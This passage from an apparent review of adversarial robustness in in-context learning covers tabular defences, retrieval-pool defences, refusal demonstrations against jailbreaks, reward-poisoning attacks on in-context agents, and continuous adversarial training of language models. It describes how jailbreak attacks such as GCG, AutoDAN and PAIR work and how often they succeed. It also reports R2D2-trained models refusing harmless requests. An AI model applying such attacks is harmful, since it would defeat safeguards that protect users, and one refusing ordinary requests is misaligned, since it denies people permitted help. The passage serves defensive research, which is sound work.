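The paper's introduction gives adversarially trained STG a score of 81.5% on LCLD, but its tables give 13.4%. The score in the tables is low because adversarial training made STG miss most of the unpaid loans even without an attack. Simonetto and colleagues, whose models Djilani and colleagues reused, had measured 12.1%. TabTransformer's 69.9%, the best defended score on LCLD, is a safer figure to use than the 81.5%.

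That leaves AICL almost 29 points behind on LCLD, but not all of the gap comes from the choice of defence. The conventional models could learn from about 915,000 loans and had their settings chosen through 100 rounds of tuning, while the in-context models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, saw 10,000 loans and mostly ran with default settings. Architecture also matters a great deal. With no defence, STG had 52.6% recall under attack on LCLD, more than either in-context model achieved with AICL. STG learns to switch off features it doesn't need, which may leave the attacker fewer to manipulate.

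URL gives a fairer comparison because its whole training set fits in the context. On URL, TabICL with AICL ranked third of the seven models, 14 to 16 points behind TabNet and STG and 8 to 23 points ahead of VIME, TabTransformer and RLN. In-context defence can therefore compete with adversarial training on some architectures, but not on the best ones.

Djilani and colleagues argue that AICL's real advantage is consistency. The three main datasets only partly support this. AICL did not collapse on LCLD as STG, TabNet and VIME did, but both AICL models scored only about 40% there, while RLN and TabTransformer scored at least 52% on all three datasets. A fourth dataset, HELOC, which records homeowners' credit histories, supports the claim better. AICL scored 35.4% with TabPFNv2 and 40.8% with TabICL on HELOC, compared with 24.5% for RLN and 2.4% for TabTransformer, though TabNet scored 100%.

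### What recall can hide

TabNet's 100% on HELOC is no evidence of robustness, because after adversarial training it labelled every row positive and so could not miss a positive row, with or without an attack. On LCLD it labelled every row negative and scored zero. Djilani and colleagues point this out in a footnote, but the same problem can affect less extreme scores, because any model can raise its recall under attack by predicting the positive class more often.

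Precision and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on clean rows show that AICL didn't get its gains by labelling far more of those rows positive. Precision is the percentage of positive predictions that are right, and MCC is high only when a model does well on both classes. With AICL, TabPFNv2's precision on LCLD went from 33.9% to 33.4% and its MCC from 25.4 to 25.0 (out of 100). On URL, its precision fell from 96.1% to 94.5%. The largest change was on WiDS, where TabICL's precision fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. Per 1,000 patients, that means about 157 false alarms instead of 137, while the model still finds about 65 of the 86 positive cases.

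A model could still classify ordinary rows normally and label anything unusual positive. That would give high recall under attack and leave clean precision almost unchanged. Ruling this out would require attacking negative rows as well and counting how many the model then labels positive, which Djilani and colleagues did not do. The omission is easy to defend for a phishing filter, since people who run honest websites have little reason to disguise them. But these scores only measure robustness to attacks on positive rows, while the robust accuracy reported for image classifiers covers every class.

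The conventional models may have gained more from this than AICL did. After adversarial training, TabNet's clean recall on WiDS rose from 79.7% to 98.4%, and RLN's on HELOC rose from 69.4% to 90.1%. Both increases suggest a shift towards positive predictions. The study doesn't report precision for the adversarially trained versions, so we can't tell how much of their lead would remain in a two-sided test.

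*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on 49 classification datasets. Its tests include poisoned data and transformed features but no search for the worst change to each query. TabPFN averaged 0.854 on clean data and 0.828 under the poisoning test that separated the two models most, while XGBoost fell from 0.828 to 0.782. TabPFN had the higher average in all nine conditions, though one difference was within the margin of error. But under the CAA attack, Djilani and colleagues found undefended TabPFNv2 ahead of XGBoost on URL and slightly behind it on LCLD and WiDS. Coping with corrupted data evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to an attacker who searches for the worst change to each query.

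### Adding perturbed examples to a retrieval pool

*On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model* (2023) points out that it was unclear whether adversarial examples in a prompt would help, because prompting updates no weights. Yu, He and colleagues (2024) tested DARD, a version of this idea, in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*.

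DARD is for systems that search a pool of labelled examples and put those most similar to the query into the prompt. A developer attacks examples from the pool, keeps the altered versions that fool the model, and adds them to the pool with their correct labels. A query full of misspellings may then retrieve similarly misspelt examples with correct labels. Unlike AICL, DARD makes its adversarial examples once and leaves the originals in place.

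Yu and colleagues tested this approach with LLaMA-2-7B on RTE, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked 7,293 examples and kept 16,206 successful variants. At first the retriever tended to fill a prompt with variants of the same example, which hurt accuracy and robustness, so they allowed only one version of each example per prompt.

They measured attack success as the fraction of clean accuracy that an attack destroys. Averaged over three attacks, which misspell words or replace them with similar ones, the results were as follows. The last column is calculated from the other two:

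| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BM25 retriever) | 71.5% | 74.1% | 18.5% |
| DARD (BM25) | 74.4% | 63.0% | 27.5% |
| None (SBERT retriever) | 72.2% | 88.2% | 8.5% |
| DARD (SBERT) | 72.2% | 58.5% | 29.9% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 60.5% | 30.5% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that DARD with the SBERT retriever beats adversarial training by 2 points in attack success rate. But the adversarially trained model has higher clean accuracy, so the two answer about the same number of attacked queries correctly. One figure in this comparison may also be a copying error, since the 77.22% success rate for the third attack on the adversarially trained model is identical to that model's clean accuracy.

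In either case, matching adversarial training here means very little. RTE has two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would score at least 50%, and both defences scored only about 30%. The developer also built DARD's pool with the same three attacks used in the test, so the result doesn't show how well DARD would work against a new kind of attack. The comparison covers only one dataset.

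Demonstrations can also include reasons for their labels. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, used language models to generate more explanations from a few human-written ones, and reported gains of over 6% on eight adversarial datasets. But these datasets are collections of difficult questions, and a model can do better on them without resisting an attacker who adapts to its prompt.

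### Refusals as demonstrations

Context can also defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model write harmful text that it would normally refuse to write. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an in-context defence that starts the conversation with one or two examples of a harmful request followed by a refusal. The developer collects these examples once and reuses them for every user.

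They tested it on about 500 harmful requests. GCG uses gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply, AutoDAN evolves a prompt with a genetic search, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request. The table gives attack success without the defence and with two refusals:

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, transferred from other models | 60% → 4% | 21% → 0% | 35% → 21% | 1% → 0% |
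| PAIR | 59% → 48% | 26% → 2% | 43% → 12% | 20% → 2% |
| GCG, adaptive | 95% → 75% | 38% → 20% | 63% → 24% | not tested |
| AutoDAN, adaptive | 91% → 81% | 54% → 27% | 55% → 23% | not tested |

In the adaptive tests, the attacker optimised the prompt with the refusals already in place. The defence still helped, but far less than in the first row. GCG's average success rate over the three open models fell from 65% to 40%. The adaptive attacks ran for only 100 steps, and a longer search might have succeeded more often.

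The defence did little harm to ordinary use. Vicuna's average score on a set of standard language tasks fell from 70.3 to 69.8, GPT-4's rose from 88.1 to 89.4, and response time increased by at most 2%. The defence is therefore easy to add to a system with other protections. Wei and colleagues did not compare it with adversarial training of the weights, which they considered impractical for such large models, so we can't tell from their results whether it is nearly as effective.

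They also offer a theory of why so few demonstrations can help. It treats the model as a mixture of a harmful part, with weight λ, and a safe part. Each refusal is evidence that the safe part is speaking. If every demonstration favours its own part by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$, then

$$k\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\Delta}\Big(\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big)$$

refusals bring the risk within ε of the safe part's own level (ε is not a perturbation budget here). With λ = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and Δ = 2, three refusals are enough. For an attacker who supplies harmful demonstrations, the term $1-\lambda$ becomes λ, and the same numbers give five.

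The theorem covers typical harmful requests, not prompts that an attacker has optimised against the refusals. It has no inner maximisation, so it gives no guarantee against GCG. It also suggests that an attacker could outweigh the refusals by adding enough demonstrations of compliance, and the experimental results are consistent with this. Against Vicuna, one harmful demonstration succeeded 8% of the time without the defence and 1% with two refusals. Ten demonstrations succeeded 87% of the time without the defence and 56% with it.

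## Adversarial training against attacks on the prompt

An attacker who edits the prompt corrupts the material that an in-context model learns from, and adversarial pretraining on clean demonstrations doesn't prepare a model for this. A developer can keep the min-max objective but give the attacker a new set of options:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\Big[\max_{\tilde C\in\mathcal{S}(C)}L\big(f_\theta(\tilde C,x),y\big)\Big].$$

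Here $\mathcal{S}(C)$ is the set of all contexts the attacker can make from the clean context $C$, for instance by replacing up to $k$ demonstrations or appending up to $M$ tokens. Such a budget often limits the number of altered items but puts little or no limit on how much each one changes.

### What one altered demonstration can do

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues give a short proof that one demonstration can be enough in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. Their tasks are linear regressions, in which each demonstration is a vector $x_i$ with a numerical label $y_i$, and the model has to predict the label of a query. A linear transformer is a simplified transformer without the softmax, the nonlinear step that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one, which makes exact analysis possible. After training, a single-layer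 linear transformer given $M$ demonstrations predicts

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,x_i^\top W x_{\text{query}},$$

where $W$ is a matrix fixed by training. Each demonstration adds one term to an average, and nothing limits the size of a term.

Suppose a prompt has 40 demonstrations, the 39 unaltered ones together contribute 2 to the prediction, and the attacker wants a prediction of 10. The altered demonstration must contribute the other 8, so its term before averaging must be 320. If $x_i^\top W x_{\text{query}}$ is 4, a label of 80 is enough. Ordinary labels in these tasks have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 80 is far outside the usual range, but the model has no mechanism for discarding outliers. The proof covers any target and any stage of training, and the attacker needs to alter only the label or only the vector. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for linear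 regression, has a similar weakness.

The theorem allows changes of any size. If each term had a maximum size, the influence of one demonstration would shrink as the prompt grew.

Anwar and colleagues also attacked eight-layer transformers with GPT-2's architecture. Altering the vector in one demonstration usually brought the prediction close to the attacker's target, but attacks that altered only labels generally needed several demonstrations. Adding layers didn't make the models more robust. Longer prompts did when the attacker could alter a fixed number of demonstrations, but not when the attacker could alter a fixed proportion.

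They then trained these transformers on prompts with one or three altered demonstrations, using five gradient steps to find each attack. Training with three altered demonstrations made the transformers considerably robust to attacks that altered seven, especially when the attacker altered the vectors. Adversarial fine-tuning for 100,000 steps worked about as well as adversarial training from scratch for 500,000. Training against altered vectors had almost no effect on accuracy on unattacked prompts, while training against altered labels lowered it moderately. Training against one kind of alteration only modestly improved robustness to the other.

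These are encouraging results on a simple task. The main measure is the prediction's distance from the attacker's target, and a prediction can be far from that target and still be wrong. Anwar and colleagues also found that attacks transferred poorly between larger transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, so transferred attacks are a weak test here too.

### Poisoned rewards

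In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. An in-context agent keeps its weights fixed and learns from the past actions and rewards in its prompt, so an attacker can mislead it by falsifying the rewards. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained an in-context agent to cope with such attacks.

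The simplest test is a bandit problem. The agent faces five slot machines (arms) with unknown average payouts between 0 and 1, and makes 500 pulls. Its regret is the total payout it loses by not always pulling the best arm. Pulling arms at random would give an average regret of about 167. On 40% of pulls, the attacker adds a false amount, fixed for each arm, to the reward that the agent sees. The attacker incurs a penalty if the five amounts have an ℓ2 norm above 3.

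AT-DPT starts as a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which has learned from clean histories to predict the best action. Adversarial training then runs for 20 rounds on 200 tasks. In each round, a separate attacker for each task learns to lower the agent's true reward, and the transformer learns to predict the best action from the poisoned history. The attackers and the transformer optimise different quantities, so this is close to a min-max problem but not exactly one.

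The baselines include Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound (UCB), two standard ways to balance trying out arms against using the best one found so far, and versions of both designed to resist corrupted rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned the resistant versions to improve their performance. The table shows regret, so lower is better:

| Algorithm | No attack | Random corruption | Attacker trained against this algorithm |
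|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| Corruption-robust UCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

AT-DPT is far ahead in the last column, but random corruption hurt it more than the trained attacker did. This suggests, as it would for an image classifier, that the optimised attack was far from the worst case. Each AT-DPT agent faced an attacker trained against a copy with a different random seed, and such a transfer attack is probably weaker than one trained against the agent itself.

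Another possible explanation is that the trained attackers' corruptions reveal information, as FGSM perturbations do when a network learns to read the label from them. An attacker that always hides the best arm in the same way leaves a pattern that the agent can learn. Results on a second bandit problem, in which the arms share features, fit this explanation. AT-DPT's regret was 2.5 under its own attacker, 3.9 without an attack and 5.3 under random corruption, though the error ranges of the first two overlap. The best baseline's regret under attack was about 35.

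An adaptive attacker, which reads the agent's past actions before choosing each false reward, raised the regret of ordinary AT-DPT to 88.1, about the same as the 90.2 of Thompson sampling against the same attacker. Training AT-DPT against adaptive attackers lowered its regret under this attack to 37.1 but raised its regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested navigation tasks, where higher scores are better. On a small grid with two goals, AT-DPT scored 242 under its own attacker. Natural policy gradient, a conventional method that practiced for 100 episodes in each environment, scored 229 under an attacker trained against it. With no attack, AT-DPT scored 267, compared with 307 for DPT without adversarial training. In a 3D environment, AT-DPT scored 105 under attack and another conventional method scored 84, with wide error ranges.

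The conventional methods learn each task separately but without adversarial training, so these results don't show whether AT-DPT matches per-task adversarial training. Training AT-DPT also requires knowing the best action in every training task. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of those actions with the second-best arm, its bandit regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

### Moving the attack from tokens to embeddings

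For language models, even finding a strong attack to train on is hard. Text consists of tokens (words or parts of words), and PGD can't take a small step from one token to another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. GCG, the gradient-guided attack described earlier, searches this space by testing hundreds of candidate replacements at every step. R2D2, an adversarial training method built on GCG, needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to attack one prompt.

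Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid this search. A language model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding, and embeddings can change by any small amount. Their continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs each embedding of a harmful request within an ℓ2 budget, taking ten gradient steps towards a harmful answer $\hat y$. It then trains the model to prefer a refusal $\tilde y$:

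$$\min_\theta\;-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid E(x)+\delta^\star)}{p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^\star)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $E(x)$ is the embedded request and $\delta^\star$ is the perturbation. The second term trains on ordinary conversations, because a model trained only to refuse may end up refusing everything. A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary conversations and penalises the trained model for moving too far from the original.

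One attack takes 20 passes, about 128 times fewer than in R2D2. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used about 166 million passes, CAPO 553,000 and CAT 234,000.

A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no real token, and a real attacker can add tokens that lie outside the budget. Robustness to embedding perturbations therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to text, so Xhonneux and colleagues tested it on 40 harmful requests. The table shows attack success before and after training, along with the share of harmless requests that the model answered:

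| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
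| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 100% → 99% |

CAT made models much more robust to GCG and AutoDAN, but PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, still succeeded often against two of the models. Scores on a test of conversation quality fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points on a 10-point scale. Fine-tuning the same way without adversarial perturbations changed GCG's success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, so the robustness came from the perturbations.

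R2D2 reduced the success rates of GCG and AutoDAN to 0%, but PAIR succeeded 60% of the time according to the results table (the text gives 40%). The model also answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the user asked politely, apparently because the harmful training requests were all phrased as commands. This didn't show up on standard knowledge tests because they didn't use the model's chat format.

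Xhonneux and colleagues also checked whether their training had merely hidden the gradients. An embedding attack with no limit on perturbation size broke every model they tried it on, as a working attack should. An attacker who runs the model and can set its embeddings directly can therefore still defeat the defence. They reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value implies that they used only four models.

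### Training on short suffixes

Research on jailbreaks also uses in-context learning to analyse adversarial training, rather than to replace it. The developer still changes the language model's weights, and the proofs use a linear transformer that learns from demonstrations as a simplified model.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, used this approach to ask how long the suffixes in training need to be. In their theory, the attacker adds demonstrations to the end of a linear regression prompt and perturbs each of them within an ℓ2 budget. Training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ such demonstrations and testing uses $M_{\text{test}}$. For inputs with $d$ features and $N$ clean demonstrations, they prove that

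$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\mathcal{O}(d)+\mathcal{O}\Big(\frac{d^2}{N}\Big)+\mathcal{O}\Big(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ means "up to a constant factor". The last term depends on the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training suffix keeps the bound the same.

The proof replaces the adversarial loss with a simpler upper bound, because the exact inner maximisation was too hard to analyse. The resulting error bound is also quite loose. Before simplification, it is always at least four times the error of a model that ignores the prompt and predicts zero. So although it limits how much harm a longer suffix can do, it doesn't show that the trained model predicts well.

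Fu and colleagues then trained five language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG, attack success correlated strongly with the ratio in the theory, with a coefficient above 0.7 on every model. For attacks not used in training, the correlation was often weak or absent, though in some of these cases training had already reduced attack success to nearly zero. Even a strong correlation doesn't confirm the square root, because any attack success rate that rose with test length and fell with training length would also correlate with the ratio.

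The practical result is easier to accept. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered attack success by at least 30% in every experiment, including those where attacks used 120-token suffixes. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

Longer training suffixes gave little extra protection against PAIR, which doesn't rely on a suffix. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training with 50-token suffixes. Adversarial training also reduced the quality of ordinary answers, although the trained models still won about half or more of their comparisons with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

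### A theory of embedding perturbations

Two of the same researchers later asked why perturbing embeddings should protect a model against altered text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, added an embedding matrix to the linear transformer. Training perturbs the embeddings within a budget ε, but at test time the attacker perturbs $M$ of the $N$ original demonstrations, each within a budget ρ. They prove that

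$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1).$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches the input in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. If they all equal 1, raising ε from 1 to 2 increases the denominator from 2 to 17 and makes the first term 8.5 times smaller. Training with larger embedding perturbations therefore gives a better guarantee against attacks on the input.

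This explanation is incomplete because training also adjusts the embedding matrix. If ε and every singular value of that matrix double, the first term doesn't change. With the matrix held fixed, a very large ε pushes every prediction towards zero, which makes the model robust but useless. The smallest MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues similarly gave every image the same label.

Fu and Wang also used the bound to design a new method, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty for unequal singular values. They compared it with CAT on 100 harmful requests, attacking each one five times. Each cell gives the result for the original model, then after CAT, then after ER-CAT. The win rate is the share of comparisons with Davinci003 that the model won, as judged by another language model:

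| Model | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
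| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

These results support CAT's robustness but show a larger loss of utility than the 2024 tests did. Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. Its robustness against PAIR was much better than Xhonneux and colleagues had found, but they used an earlier version of Mistral and different training settings. CAT is still much faster than training on token attacks, taking about 16 minutes to train Vicuna, while short-suffix training took almost 14 hours.

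ER-CAT's advantage over CAT is less certain. It improved Vicuna's answers greatly but made the model somewhat less robust, made Llama-2 more robust with little change in its answers, and lowered Llama-3.1's win rate by another 16 points. Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. A lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna. They varied the strength of the new penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 and found little effect, but without a run at zero, we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.
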